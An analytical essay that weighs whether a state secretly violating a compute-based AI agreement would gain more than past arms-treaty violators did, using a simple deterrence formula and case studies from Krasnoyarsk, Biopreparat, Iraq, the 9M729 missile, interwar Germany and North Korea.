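# Would secretly breaking an AI agreement pay better than secretly breaking weapons agreements did?

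## What decides whether secret cheating pays?

In an arms agreement, states accept limits on weapons they could otherwise build, test or deploy. Some agreements cap numbers, as the American and Soviet treaties on long-range missiles did. Others ban a class of weapon or an activity such as nuclear testing. Analysts now discuss similar agreements for artificial intelligence (AI), and an old worry has returned that one party will sign, carry on in secret and gain an advantage nobody can take away. Governments did cheat on weapons agreements, and historians can look up what they gained. There is no such record for AI, only an argument that the gains from cheating would be much larger.

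Rivals sign arms agreements because an arms race can leave both of them poorer and no safer. Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* treats the idea that even hostile states share military interests as the fundamental postulate of arms control. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum that illustrates this reasoning. Britain and Russia could each build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum left out the possibility that neither would build, which is the outcome an arms agreement aims for.

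However, each side may do even better by building while the other holds back. A covert violation is a breach of an agreement that the violator tries to hide from the other parties. Breakout is a rapid move, secret or open, from compliance to a forbidden capability before others can respond. A covert violation can be the first stage of a breakout, or it can continue for years without becoming one.

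States fear such violations because military power is relative, so a hundred extra missiles matter only in comparison with what the rival has. Grieco (1988) gave the standard statement of this worry about relative gains in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. Lieshout quotes him as saying that a state will turn down or leave an arrangement that brings it large benefits if it believes its partners are benefiting more. Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that this obstructs cooperation between two rivals but found that it matters much less once there are several. Grieco challenged the assumptions behind that result in Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be close to the two-rival case, where both Grieco and Snidal thought the problem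 was real.

A violation also frightens its victim less if the victim could absorb the damage. Jervis argued that states in this position find it easier to trust a rival because they can wait and see. His example is the American dispute over whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. They disagreed about how dangerous a Soviet lead would be, and the argument over secret AI projects is about much the same question.

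### The basic calculation

Suppose that a government is weighing a covert violation. Let G be its gain if rivals fail to catch it in time, L its loss if they succeed, and q the probability that they succeed. On average, cheating pays when

(1 − q)G > qL

Adding qG to both sides gives G > q(G + L), so rivals need q to be at least G/(G + L) to deter the violation.

If the prize for cheating is 1 and the penalty is 4 (G = 1 and L = 4), the required probability of detection is 20 percent, which an inspection system that misses many violations might still achieve. If the prize rises to 20 and the penalty stays the same, the required probability rises to 20/24, or about 83 percent. Rivals could bring it back down to 20 percent only by raising the penalty to 80, and few penalties short of war seem that severe. With a prize of 100 and a penalty of 4, the required probability is about 96 percent.

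A rival catches a cheater "in time" only if it discovers the secret weapon while it can still do something about it. The response window is the time between the start of a secret advance and the last moment at which a rival can still respond, and q is the chance that the rival both discovers the advance and reacts within that window.

The quantities are also guesses, and a government deciding whether to cheat will rely on its own. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about advanced AI, regardless of its real state. A government that wrongly estimates G at 20 will use that figure when deciding whether to cheat.

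Rivals can try to raise q by inspecting harder, but inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn things that would help their own side attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, with one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. Where the trade-off is severe, any monitoring strong enough to reassure one state exposes the other, and no deal survives. A large G calls for a higher q, and the monitoring needed to reach it may be more than the other side can safely allow.

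The model's mathematical condition for a stable deal is similar to G/(G + L) but more detailed. Arming costs money and may fail, and a violator whom the monitor catches loses the deal's future benefits. Unlike the simple formula, the model also allows for cases where even certain detection will not deter cheating, because a secret effort can succeed before the monitoring state reacts. This happens if the prize is large enough compared with what the deal saves the two sides.

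How much uncertainty to accept is ultimately a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a seismologist. Later that year the two governments signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which they could not verify without intrusive inspection.

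### Why detection is only half of deterrence

Detecting a violation makes no difference unless other governments respond to it. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in "After Detection—What?", an article in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Iklé (1960), *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, had already argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government that expects to gain from cheating even if it is caught. The government may find ways to discourage its rivals from reacting, get around their reaction or absorb its effects.

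*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of military response. One kind, restorative measures, puts the injured side back where it would have stood without the agreement. Iklé thought these measures a weak deterrent, since the cheater can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the worst that can happen to the cheater is a return to the starting point, L is about zero, so G/(G + L) is about one and detection must be nearly certain to deter.

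Punitive measures go further. The injured states conclude that the violator is hostile, give up on negotiated restraint and arm until the violator is worse off than before it cheated. That makes L substantial, but it also requires what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" of heavier defence spending and the risk of a sharper arms race. He was not confident that governments would make it. The injured party might prefer to protect some other policy, and he observed that people around the world soon forget violations.

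Doubt about whether rivals will respond weakens deterrence as much as doubt about whether they will detect cheating. If rivals who catch a cheater act only half the time, and the cheater otherwise keeps its gain, then deterrence requires the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response to reach G/(G + L), where G is the gain from cheating and L is the loss if rivals respond. With G = 1 and L = 4, the required chance of detection doubles from 20 to 40 percent. With G = 20 and L still 4, it would have to be about 167 percent, so even perfect inspection would not deter cheating.

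The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) reports that many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected Washington to lack either the means or the will to answer Soviet violations. They concluded that the treaties were a bad deal no matter how closely anyone monitored compliance. In 2001 Roberts pointed to far more mechanisms for dealing with violators than Iklé had foreseen, including specialised commissions, tailored sanctions and a role for the UN Security Council. But he found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without regime change in the violating state.

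### Which violations matter

No monitoring system finds every breach, and many breaches are not worth a crisis, so American officials relied on a standard of military significance, under which a violation matters only if it could change the military balance before others respond. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, gave the best-known version during Senate hearings on the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Under his definition, quoted in Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*, verification is effective if the United States can detect any militarily significant breach "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the breach. When Secretary of State James Baker repeated the test in 1992, he added that monitoring should detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

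Baker's addition reflected an older disagreement. In the 1970s, officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they could catch significant violations in time. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch smaller violations, because it believed that letting a rival violate treaties at will was politically damaging. The Congressional Research Service observes that, in practice, officials defending a treaty before the Senate applied much the same test under either name.

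Analysts who agreed on the standard still disagreed about particular cases. Allan Krass, in SIPRI's *Verification*, concluded that monitoring deters militarily significant secret violations but does little about states that stretch ambiguous limits to see what happens. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued instead that Soviet violations had gone undeterred and had often been significant, with a missile-tracking radar at Krasnoyarsk among the worst examples. Hafemeister agrees that the radar was a clear violation but denies that it mattered militarily, because it could do little to help shoot down American missiles. The Soviet Union later corrected the breach, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Hafemeister's approach is better because it considers what the radar would have let the Soviet Union do. A violation can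 also be significant to some parties and not others. Roberts points out that in treaties with many members, a violation that threatens one party may not concern most of the others, who will be slow to join in punishing it.

Nitze's test suits violations that take years to grow from harmless to dangerous, because rivals have a fair chance of noticing them during that time. It would be much harder to apply to a violation that looks trivial in its first months and overwhelming soon afterwards.

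### Bounded and compounding advantage

A secret factory that makes ten missiles a month gives its owner 120 after a year and 240 after two. To go faster, the owner must build and hide a second factory. This is a bounded advantage, a gain that stops growing or grows only as fast as the violator adds resources. A compounding advantage is a gain that helps its holder make further gains faster. For example, a lead of 1 that doubles every six months becomes 4 after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three.

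The figures are invented, but the difference matters for deterrence. Compounding increases G, so rivals need a higher q. It may also leave them less time to respond, which would lower the q they can achieve.

The case for expecting this of AI starts with how developers build it. They train AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. These chips and the power to run them are called compute, which developers also use to run models and experiment on them. A common unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip. Developers can also get more capability from the same compute by improving their algorithms and training methods, which is called software progress. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little human help.

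Together these make a feedback loop possible, in which AI systems find better software that makes them more capable researchers, so the work speeds up without extra chips. If each improvement makes the next one come faster, AI progress accelerates in what is called a software intelligence explosion. Stockpiling missiles doesn't speed up the design of new missiles in this way.

An agreement to restrain AI would probably start with compute, because data centres and their power supplies are visible and hard to move. Daley sketches a deliberately demanding version between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and allow the run to be monitored. A government could cheat by training a large model on chips it had kept secret.

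Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead would be durable and decisive, the leading state has little reason to accept monitoring. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, and an AI race for a lasting monopoly might offer no comparable basis for agreement. Daley leaves open which of these situations is the actual one.

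### The claim in five premises

Secret cheating would pay better in AI than it did in weapons only if five things are true. If any of the four that concern AI is false, either G would shrink towards the size of an ordinary weapons gain or rivals would have a better chance of stopping the violator.

1. **Weapons gains were bounded.** Past violators got a stockpile, a radar or a missile, and rivals could offset it. If some of them got a good deal more than that, AI would be less of a new case.

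2. **AI progress compounds.** Automated AI research has to produce enough software progress to keep the loop accelerating. It also has to escape a compute bottleneck, a limit on research speed that comes from having too few chips for experiments, however many AI researchers there are.

3. **A hidden project has enough compute.** The violator must conceal enough chips and electricity to run the loop at a useful speed, while rivals are looking for exactly those things.

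4. **Rivals cannot respond in time.** The response window has to close before other governments notice, agree on what they are seeing and act, whether by sanctions, by sabotage or by resuming their own AI work.

5. **The lead becomes decisive power.** More capable AI has to turn into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that it would, because he expects nuclear-armed states to keep their ability to retaliate.

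## What did most secret violators of weapons agreements gain?

The first of the five premises is that secret violations of weapons agreements brought only bounded gains. We can test it against four well-documented cases: a Soviet radar, a Soviet biological weapons programme, an Iraqi attempt to build a nuclear bomb and a Russian cruise missile. In each case, the gain is whatever the violator could do only by breaking the agreement, or could do more cheaply that way.

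### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles. Such a defence needs very large radars, which took the Soviet Union five to seven years to build, so American negotiators expected to detect a forbidden defence before it was finished. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, where they could warn of an attack but were poorly placed to direct interceptors over the interior.

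In 1979 the Soviet leadership reportedly decided to build an early-warning radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. The fullest account is *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control. The radar's two main buildings, about 55 and 82 metres tall, were too big to hide from satellites, so Moscow lied about their purpose and said the radar was for tracking objects in space. But in an internal note, the Communist Party defence specialist Katayev (1986) accepted that the radar's orientation contradicted the treaty.

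American intelligence found the site in July 1983. A declassified CIA report estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier. The site went unnoticed for that long mainly because American analysts had no particular reason to search that part of Siberia, rather than because the Soviets hid it cleverly.

Most former Soviet officials say the motive was to save money. A legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building on permafrost with no good road or rail link. They expected Washington to find the radar quickly and dismiss it as a technical breach. If they are right, Moscow hoped to gain a cheaper building site.

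The Krasnoyarsk radar would have closed the last gap in the Soviet early-warning network, but Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, found that the gap was not a serious problem. The only American missiles that could exploit it were Trident C-4s on submarines in the Pacific. These could not destroy hardened military targets, so they were unlikely to be used for a disarming first strike. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* noted that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same job legally.

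Defence Secretary Carlucci warned in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci to the President's Assistant* that the radar could supply a key element of a nationwide missile defence. The CIA thought the radar was mainly for early warning, but one of its officers told Congress that the radar's tracking data could also feed a missile defence, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). That potential vulnerability weakens the Pentagon's case, because a radar that directs a missile defence has to survive the start of an attack.

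The question was never tested, because the Soviet Union stopped building the radar in October 1988 and later demolished it without ever operating it. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told parliament a year after construction stopped that the station, which he compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, openly violated the treaty. Washington had raised the radar with Moscow since 1983, at first in the treaty's joint commission and from 1985 increasingly between ministers and presidents, but had imposed no penalty specific to it. President Reagan did announce general responses to Soviet violations in May 1986. He sped up a cruise missile programme and stopped observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range weapons.

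*Early warning*, an inventory kept by the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project, lists a newer radar operating in the same district in 2026. The newer radar breaks no treaty, because the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then greatly expanded its own germ weapons programme. Much of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox and built plants that could make some agents by the ton. The programme's total cost is uncertain.

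The first strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a review of the US government's reports on the subject by the official then responsible for arms control, shows that the United States was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of running an offensive programme by 1984. Western governments still had little idea of the programme's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

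The Soviet Union kept the scale of its germ weapons programme secret for more than 15 years. It also had the field largely to itself, since the United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969. Yet there is no known case in which the programme won Moscow a concession or changed the outcome of a crisis. This suggests that a hidden monopoly on a terrible weapon is not enough to give a country power over its rivals.

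The weapons themselves are part of the explanation. Germ weapons take days to work, depend on the weather and, if the disease is contagious, may infect the attacker's own population. They could have killed enormous numbers of people, but so could the thousands of nuclear warheads the Soviet Union already had, and using either would have risked nuclear retaliation. The programme was never tested in a war, so its wartime value is a matter of judgement.

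The response was mild. Britain and the United States pressed the matter privately, and in 1992 they agreed with Russia on mutual visits to biological sites, but the visits lapsed within a few years. In 2005 the United States still judged that Russia had an offensive programme, according to the American compliance reports that Ford reviews. In its 2010 report it was more cautious and found no sign that current research had a forbidden purpose. In 2020 it still could not conclude that Russia had destroyed or converted everything it inherited. Moscow therefore got away with this violation more completely than with the radar, though it is hard to say what it gained militarily.

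### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. In practice the inspectors visited the sites Iraq declared. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government set out to enrich uranium in secret, partly in buildings the inspectors did not enter. Its main technique was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the 1940s and then dropped as wasteful. Few foreign analysts were watching for it. The programme employed thousands of people and probably cost billions of dollars.

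Iraq's enrichment effort came to light because Iraq lost a war over something else. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. Koch and colleagues recount that an important aim of the coalition's bombing was to destroy Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological capabilities, but it failed to eliminate them. The UN Security Council then required Iraq to declare all such work and accept inspectors with wide powers. The inspectors uncovered the enrichment effort within months, and in 1995 a senior defector prompted Iraq to reveal much more.

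By the start of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had made only small amounts of enriched uranium, well below weapons grade. After invading Kuwait, it also began a crash effort to build one bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection, but the war ended that effort. Later estimates of how much longer Iraq needed to build a working weapon range from about a year to several years.

Iraq gained nothing militarily, but only because its nuclear programme failed, so this case supports the premise less firmly than the other three. A first nuclear weapon would have let Iraq take far greater risks against its neighbours than another thousand tanks would have. If Saddam had waited a few years before invading Kuwait, he might have had one.

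Iraq also suffered much more for its violations than Moscow did for either Soviet programme. It endured years of sanctions and inspections, and the United States and Britain invaded in 2003, partly because they believed Iraq had kept forbidden weapons. They found that it had destroyed nearly all of them, most soon after the 1991 war. In 1997, the IAEA gained stronger powers to look for undeclared sites in countries that accept those powers.

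### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 2004 Russia was openly saying it wanted to end or change the treaty. It probably began secret work on a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, by the middle of that decade, and flight tests started in 2008. The treaty let a country test sea- or air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 that Russia had disguised its tests by firing the 9M729 over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one, so that each test looked legal by itself.

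The United States knew about the tests fairly soon, but it acted slowly. It raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and announced a violation in July 2014. Russia had fielded the first units by early 2017 and later deployed several battalions. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty that August. Russia has never admitted a violation or published what the missile cost.

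Unlike the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Iraqi bomb, the 9M729 missile became a working weapon. *Russia Cheats* (Schneider, 2016) quotes an American official who described it as state of the art and able to threaten the European continent. Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had begun firing it at Ukrainian targets.

The gain was still modest, because the treaty covered only missiles launched from the ground. Russia could strike the same European targets with cruise missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed. The 9M729 gave Russia more launchers, on trucks that are cheaper than ships and hard to find, at a time when the United States had none. But that lead did not prevent a response. The Pentagon began research on comparable missiles before the United States left the treaty, and in 2024 Germany agreed to host long-range American missiles.

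### Why the gains stayed bounded

Several features of weapons limited these gains. A secret AI project would have to lack most of those features to bring a violator much larger gains.

The violators' main rivals already had enough weapons to deter them. By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other. A new radar or missile did not change that unless it could stop retaliation, which is why Pentagon officials worried about the Krasnoyarsk radar. Even if the radar was meant for missile defence, that defence would also have needed large numbers of interceptors, which the Soviet Union would have had to build in view of American satellites.

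Extra weapons also become less useful as their number grows. Suppose that one missile has a 70 percent chance of destroying an enemy missile silo. If the attacker fires n missiles and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying the silo is

1 − 0.3ⁿ

One missile has a 70 percent chance of destroying a silo. A second raises the chance to 91 percent, and a third raises it only to about 97 percent. No number of missiles aimed at silos would help against submarines the attacker cannot find.

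Schneider reports, for example, that in the 1990s Russia was late in eliminating silos under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, and so had 28 more SS-18 missiles than it was allowed. At ten warheads per missile, that comes to 280 extra warheads, a little under 5 percent of the 6,000 that START allowed each side under its counting rules. The extra warheads added little to what Russia could already do, though they would have been a frightening arsenal for a country that had no others.

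Violators also had to expose their weapons to get much use out of them. A missile needs flight tests to prove it reliable, then crews, bases and exercises. A radar stands in the open for years before anyone switches it on. These steps gave rivals repeated chances to notice, although the 9M729 missile shows that a clever test programme can confuse them for a while. The biological programme was the least exposed. Its laboratories and fermenters looked much like those of a drug company, and it took an accident and a defector to reveal it. Some weapons were therefore much easier to hide than others, and the radar is not a typical case for comparison with AI.

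Finally, a weapon cannot frighten a rival who does not know about it. To win a concession with a secret weapon, its owner has to reveal it, and the rival can then start to respond. The owner can instead save it for a surprise attack, but that is worth doing only if the attack would succeed despite the rival's other forces. The Soviet Union had no such use for its anthrax. Russia kept denying that it had broken the INF Treaty even as it deployed the missile, and this denial limited how openly it could threaten anyone with the missile.

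This pattern describes countries that added to existing arsenals against well-armed rivals. Iraq fits badly because it had no nuclear weapons and was trying to build its first, so the rule that each extra weapon adds less did not yet apply.

### Did the violations matter?

When the Senate approved START in 1992, it required the president to list violations and acts of compliance under five arms agreements and compare their military significance. The report, issued in March 1993, had 11 pages on violations, a little over two on compliance and a little over one on the comparison. Hafemeister, a physicist who worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from 1990 to 1992, thought this was poor work and made his own comparison of Soviet violations and compliance under the INF Treaty.

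The report listed six INF violations from the treaty's first years, such as moving missiles on their launchers instead of separately, leaving two missiles at a base that should have been cleared of them, and refusing for ten days to let Americans x-ray missiles leaving a Soviet factory. Hafemeister attributed most of these violations to sloppiness and disputes over procedure, and judged none of them militarily significant. A seventh, probable violation was more serious. The Soviet Union had quietly supplied 72 SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. It had also destroyed 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, while the United States had removed 856 warheads. The undeclared missiles came to about 4 percent of the number the Soviets destroyed.

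His conclusion is convincing for the INF Treaty as it stood in the early 1990s, but it does not generalise much beyond that. He thought well of arms control and had been on the committee staff that wanted the assessment. He examined only one treaty in detail, discussed the Krasnoyarsk radar briefly and did not assess the biological programme. He published in 2005, before anyone outside Russia knew of the 9M729.

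The critics count more violations. Schneider, a retired Pentagon official now at the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that cheating has given Russia more weapons, more effective ones and sometimes lower costs. Besides the SS-18s, he cites a missile that Russia declared as having a single warhead but then tested with several. This led to a new multiple-warhead missile that Russia still deploys. He also cites battlefield nuclear weapons that Moscow pledged to eliminate by 2000 but kept and modernised. In 2007 Russia suspended inspections under a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which reportedly helped hide its preparations for attacking Georgia the next year.

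In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for the same institute, Dodge (2026) adds that violators have rarely faced serious consequences. In her account, democratic leaders who have promised voters that a treaty will make them safer are slow to admit that the other side is breaking it, and their own countries go on obeying it in the meantime. Koch and colleagues found that fear of the consequences did not prevent the violation in any of the four cases they examined. Only the Krasnoyarsk case ended in a peaceful return to compliance.

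### Facts and yardsticks

Some of these disagreements are factual, and evidence can settle at least one of them. Schneider writes that the Soviet Union probably tested nuclear weapons well above the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and that this apparently helped it build better warheads. Hafemeister, who worked on this question at the State Department in 1987, disputes this and has much the stronger case. Six American agencies split three to three on the question that year. They estimated the size of explosions from seismic waves, and the answer depended on how they corrected for differences between the rock at the Soviet test site and the rock in Nevada. The correction then in use was too small, which made Soviet tests look bigger than they were. In 1988 Americans measured an explosion at the Soviet site directly, and in 1990 the US government withdrew the charge.

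Other factual claims remain open. Schneider suggests that some Russian air-defence missiles can double as forbidden nuclear missiles against ground targets, but he relies on a Russian journalist and says the conclusion holds only if the journalist is right. The institute's own writers also disagree about why the Krasnoyarsk radar came down. Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to years of American firmness and put Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power second. Dodge credits political change in Moscow and says American pressure had little to do with it. The timing partly supports Dodge, because the same American demand had achieved nothing before the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted better relations with the West. But without that demand, Gorbachev would have had no obvious reason to tear down the radar.

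More of the disagreement is about how to measure a gain. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1985 that "all deliberate Soviet violations are equally important" as breaches of legal or political commitments. In the same report, it conceded that some had little apparent military significance but worried that they would become precedents for more threatening ones. Hafemeister could agree about the military effects and still reach the opposite conclusion, because he did not count the precedents that violations might set.

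The two sides also use different baselines. Hafemeister asks how much better off the Soviet Union was than if it had complied fully, while Dodge often asks how much worse off the United States was than if it had signed nothing. She counts it as a Soviet success that the ABM Treaty held back American missile defences while the Soviet Union built more offensive missiles. That may be a good argument against the treaty, but the treaty would have held back American defences even if Moscow had fully complied, so the example doesn't show what Moscow gained by cheating secretly.

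The critics have a stronger case when they complain about slow responses. Ford helped manage the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty, which came more than ten years after the first 9M729 flight tests. At a symposium published as the National Institute for Public Policy's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), he called that gap "disgracefully long". In terms of the earlier formula, he and Dodge are saying that L, the violator's loss if rivals respond, was close to zero. A government that expects to lose nothing will cheat for a small gain. Weak responses can therefore explain why violations were common even if none of them gained the violator much.

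The delay did less harm than it might have because Russia's advantage was limited and grew slowly. Over those ten years Russia went from a first test to several battalions. When the United States finally acted, it faced more of the same missile, but its options were much the same as they would have been years earlier.

The institute's 2018 study does not measure such advantages. Koch and colleagues asked the same 12 questions about each case, including what the violator hoped to gain and how others responded, but not what military advantage it ended up with. Their choice of cases also explains much of their pessimism. Two of the four are interwar Germany, which rearmed, and North Korea, which got the bomb, and both gained far more than the Soviet Union did at Krasnoyarsk.

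## Which weapons violations paid best, and why?

Germany and North Korea gained far more from breaking arms agreements than Moscow did from its radar, its germ weapons or its cruise missile. Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles through the 1920s, and by 1940 it had overrun much of Europe. North Korea broke the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and now has dozens of nuclear warheads. Of all the weapons violations, these two are the most likely to have produced the runaway gain that some people expect from secret AI.

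### Germany after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, heavy artillery, submarines and military aircraft. It also abolished the General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars, and let Allied inspectors go anywhere in the country. The army began evading these terms at once. It re-created the General Staff under the name Truppenamt, or Troops Office. From 1925, designers from Krupp, a leading arms maker, worked under a false name on new artillery and a family of tanks they called tractors.

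Other work moved abroad. Shipyards in Spain, Finland and Turkey built German-designed submarines and let German crews run the sea trials. In the Soviet Union, the German army ran a flying school at Lipetsk and a tank school near Kazan. Koch and colleagues report that almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at Lipetsk, where every German aircraft maker tested its prototypes. Some of the foreign work broke only the spirit of the treaty, which did not explicitly forbid German firms from making arms in other countries.

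*The imposed gift of Versailles* (Hantke and Spoerer, 2010) reports that Germany's secret rearmament in the 1920s never cost more than 10 percent of its open military budget. That budget was 0.93 percent of GDP in 1928, so the secret part came to less than 0.1 percent of GDP. France and Britain were each spending more than 2.5 percent of GDP on their forces. The secret work also produced very few weapons. Krupp and Rheinmetall built only four of the light "tractors" between them.

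Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and greatly expanded the rearmament effort, at first still in secret. Krupp was to deliver 100 tanks by March 1934 and another 650 by March 1935. In March 1935 Hitler renounced the disarmament clauses, brought back conscription and announced an army of 500,000. *Armaments Expenditures 1928-1943*, from German History in Documents and Images, shows that military spending then rose steadily, both in total and as a share of national income. Estimates of the increase between 1933 and 1938 range from about tenfold to more than 25-fold.

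Nearly all of Germany's later weapons came from rearmament under Hitler, most of it in the open. The secret work of the 1920s saved time, because by 1933 Germany already had designs for tanks and aircraft, officers who had practised with them, and a staff that had planned for a larger army. By 1934 the navy had also smuggled in the parts for 12 submarines, which were stored at Kiel for assembly.

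The historian Ian Johnson makes the strongest case for the hidden work, writing in War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* that Germany's secret cooperation with the Soviet Union had a "decisive impact" on the origins of the Second World War. University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance*, an account of his later book, goes further, saying Germany could not have built its forces in six years without that partnership. This is probably too strong, because Germany had other places to learn, including foreign shipyards and the state airline Lufthansa, which provided cover for training pilots. Without the Soviet bases, Germany would probably have rearmed later or less well, though nobody can say by how many years. Even a short delay could have mattered, because Britain and France were also rearming by the late 1930s.

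Some of Germany's advantage came from obeying the treaty. The army scrapped almost all its old tanks and heavy guns, as the treaty required. Its commander, Hans von Seeckt, reportedly welcomed this because Germany's next army would have modern equipment while the French and British kept their ageing stocks. The treaty also required soldiers to serve for at least 12 years, to stop Germany from training large numbers of men in quick succession. The army used those years to turn them into a skilled core for later expansion.

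Secrecy also helped Hitler by making Germany's strength hard to assess. Germany had earlier hidden weapons it possessed, but by March 1936 it was hiding how few it had. That month, Hitler sent a weak force into the Rhineland, a border region that the treaty had demilitarised. Koch and colleagues write that historians agree French or British troops could have driven the force out quickly. But both governments greatly overestimated German strength, and France would not act without Britain.

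### North Korea's first bomb

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off inspections until 1992. It then declared 90 grams of plutonium, and inspectors soon found discrepancies in its figures. It refused to let them into two undeclared sites and announced that it would leave the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 the United States considered using force and concluded that a war might cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. It settled for the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium reactors and related plants in return for promised fuel oil and two power reactors.

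Roberts noted in 2001 that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, gave sanctions part of the credit for North Korea's decision. The deal collapsed the following year. The United States had learned that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium, which gave it a second route to a bomb, and North Korean officials privately admitted it in October 2002. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted its frozen plants and left the NPT in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but North Korea gave one day and argued that its 1993 notice had covered the rest. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

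North Korea made that first bomb with plutonium from reactor fuel that the 1994 deal had left in the country, not with uranium from its secret enrichment programme. It therefore took the last steps to the bomb openly, over almost four years. Its rivals still feared a war, and the UN Security Council imposed no sanctions until July 2006. Enrichment mattered later, and many outsiders doubted that the programme was substantial until 2010, when North Korea showed a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory a plant with 2,000 centrifuges.

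Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that North Korea had about 60 warheads in January 2026 and enough material for at least 90. It is also developing missiles to reach the United States, which is far beyond the range of the artillery that could always devastate Seoul. *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (PBS News, 2026) reported that in November 2026 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, toured nuclear plants and called for more weapons, days after ignoring President Trump's offer to meet. According to Zwirko (2026), in *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone*, Kim also denied that North Korea wanted other countries to recognise its nuclear status. With these weapons, Kim can turn down an American president without much fear of attack, even though his country is small and poor.

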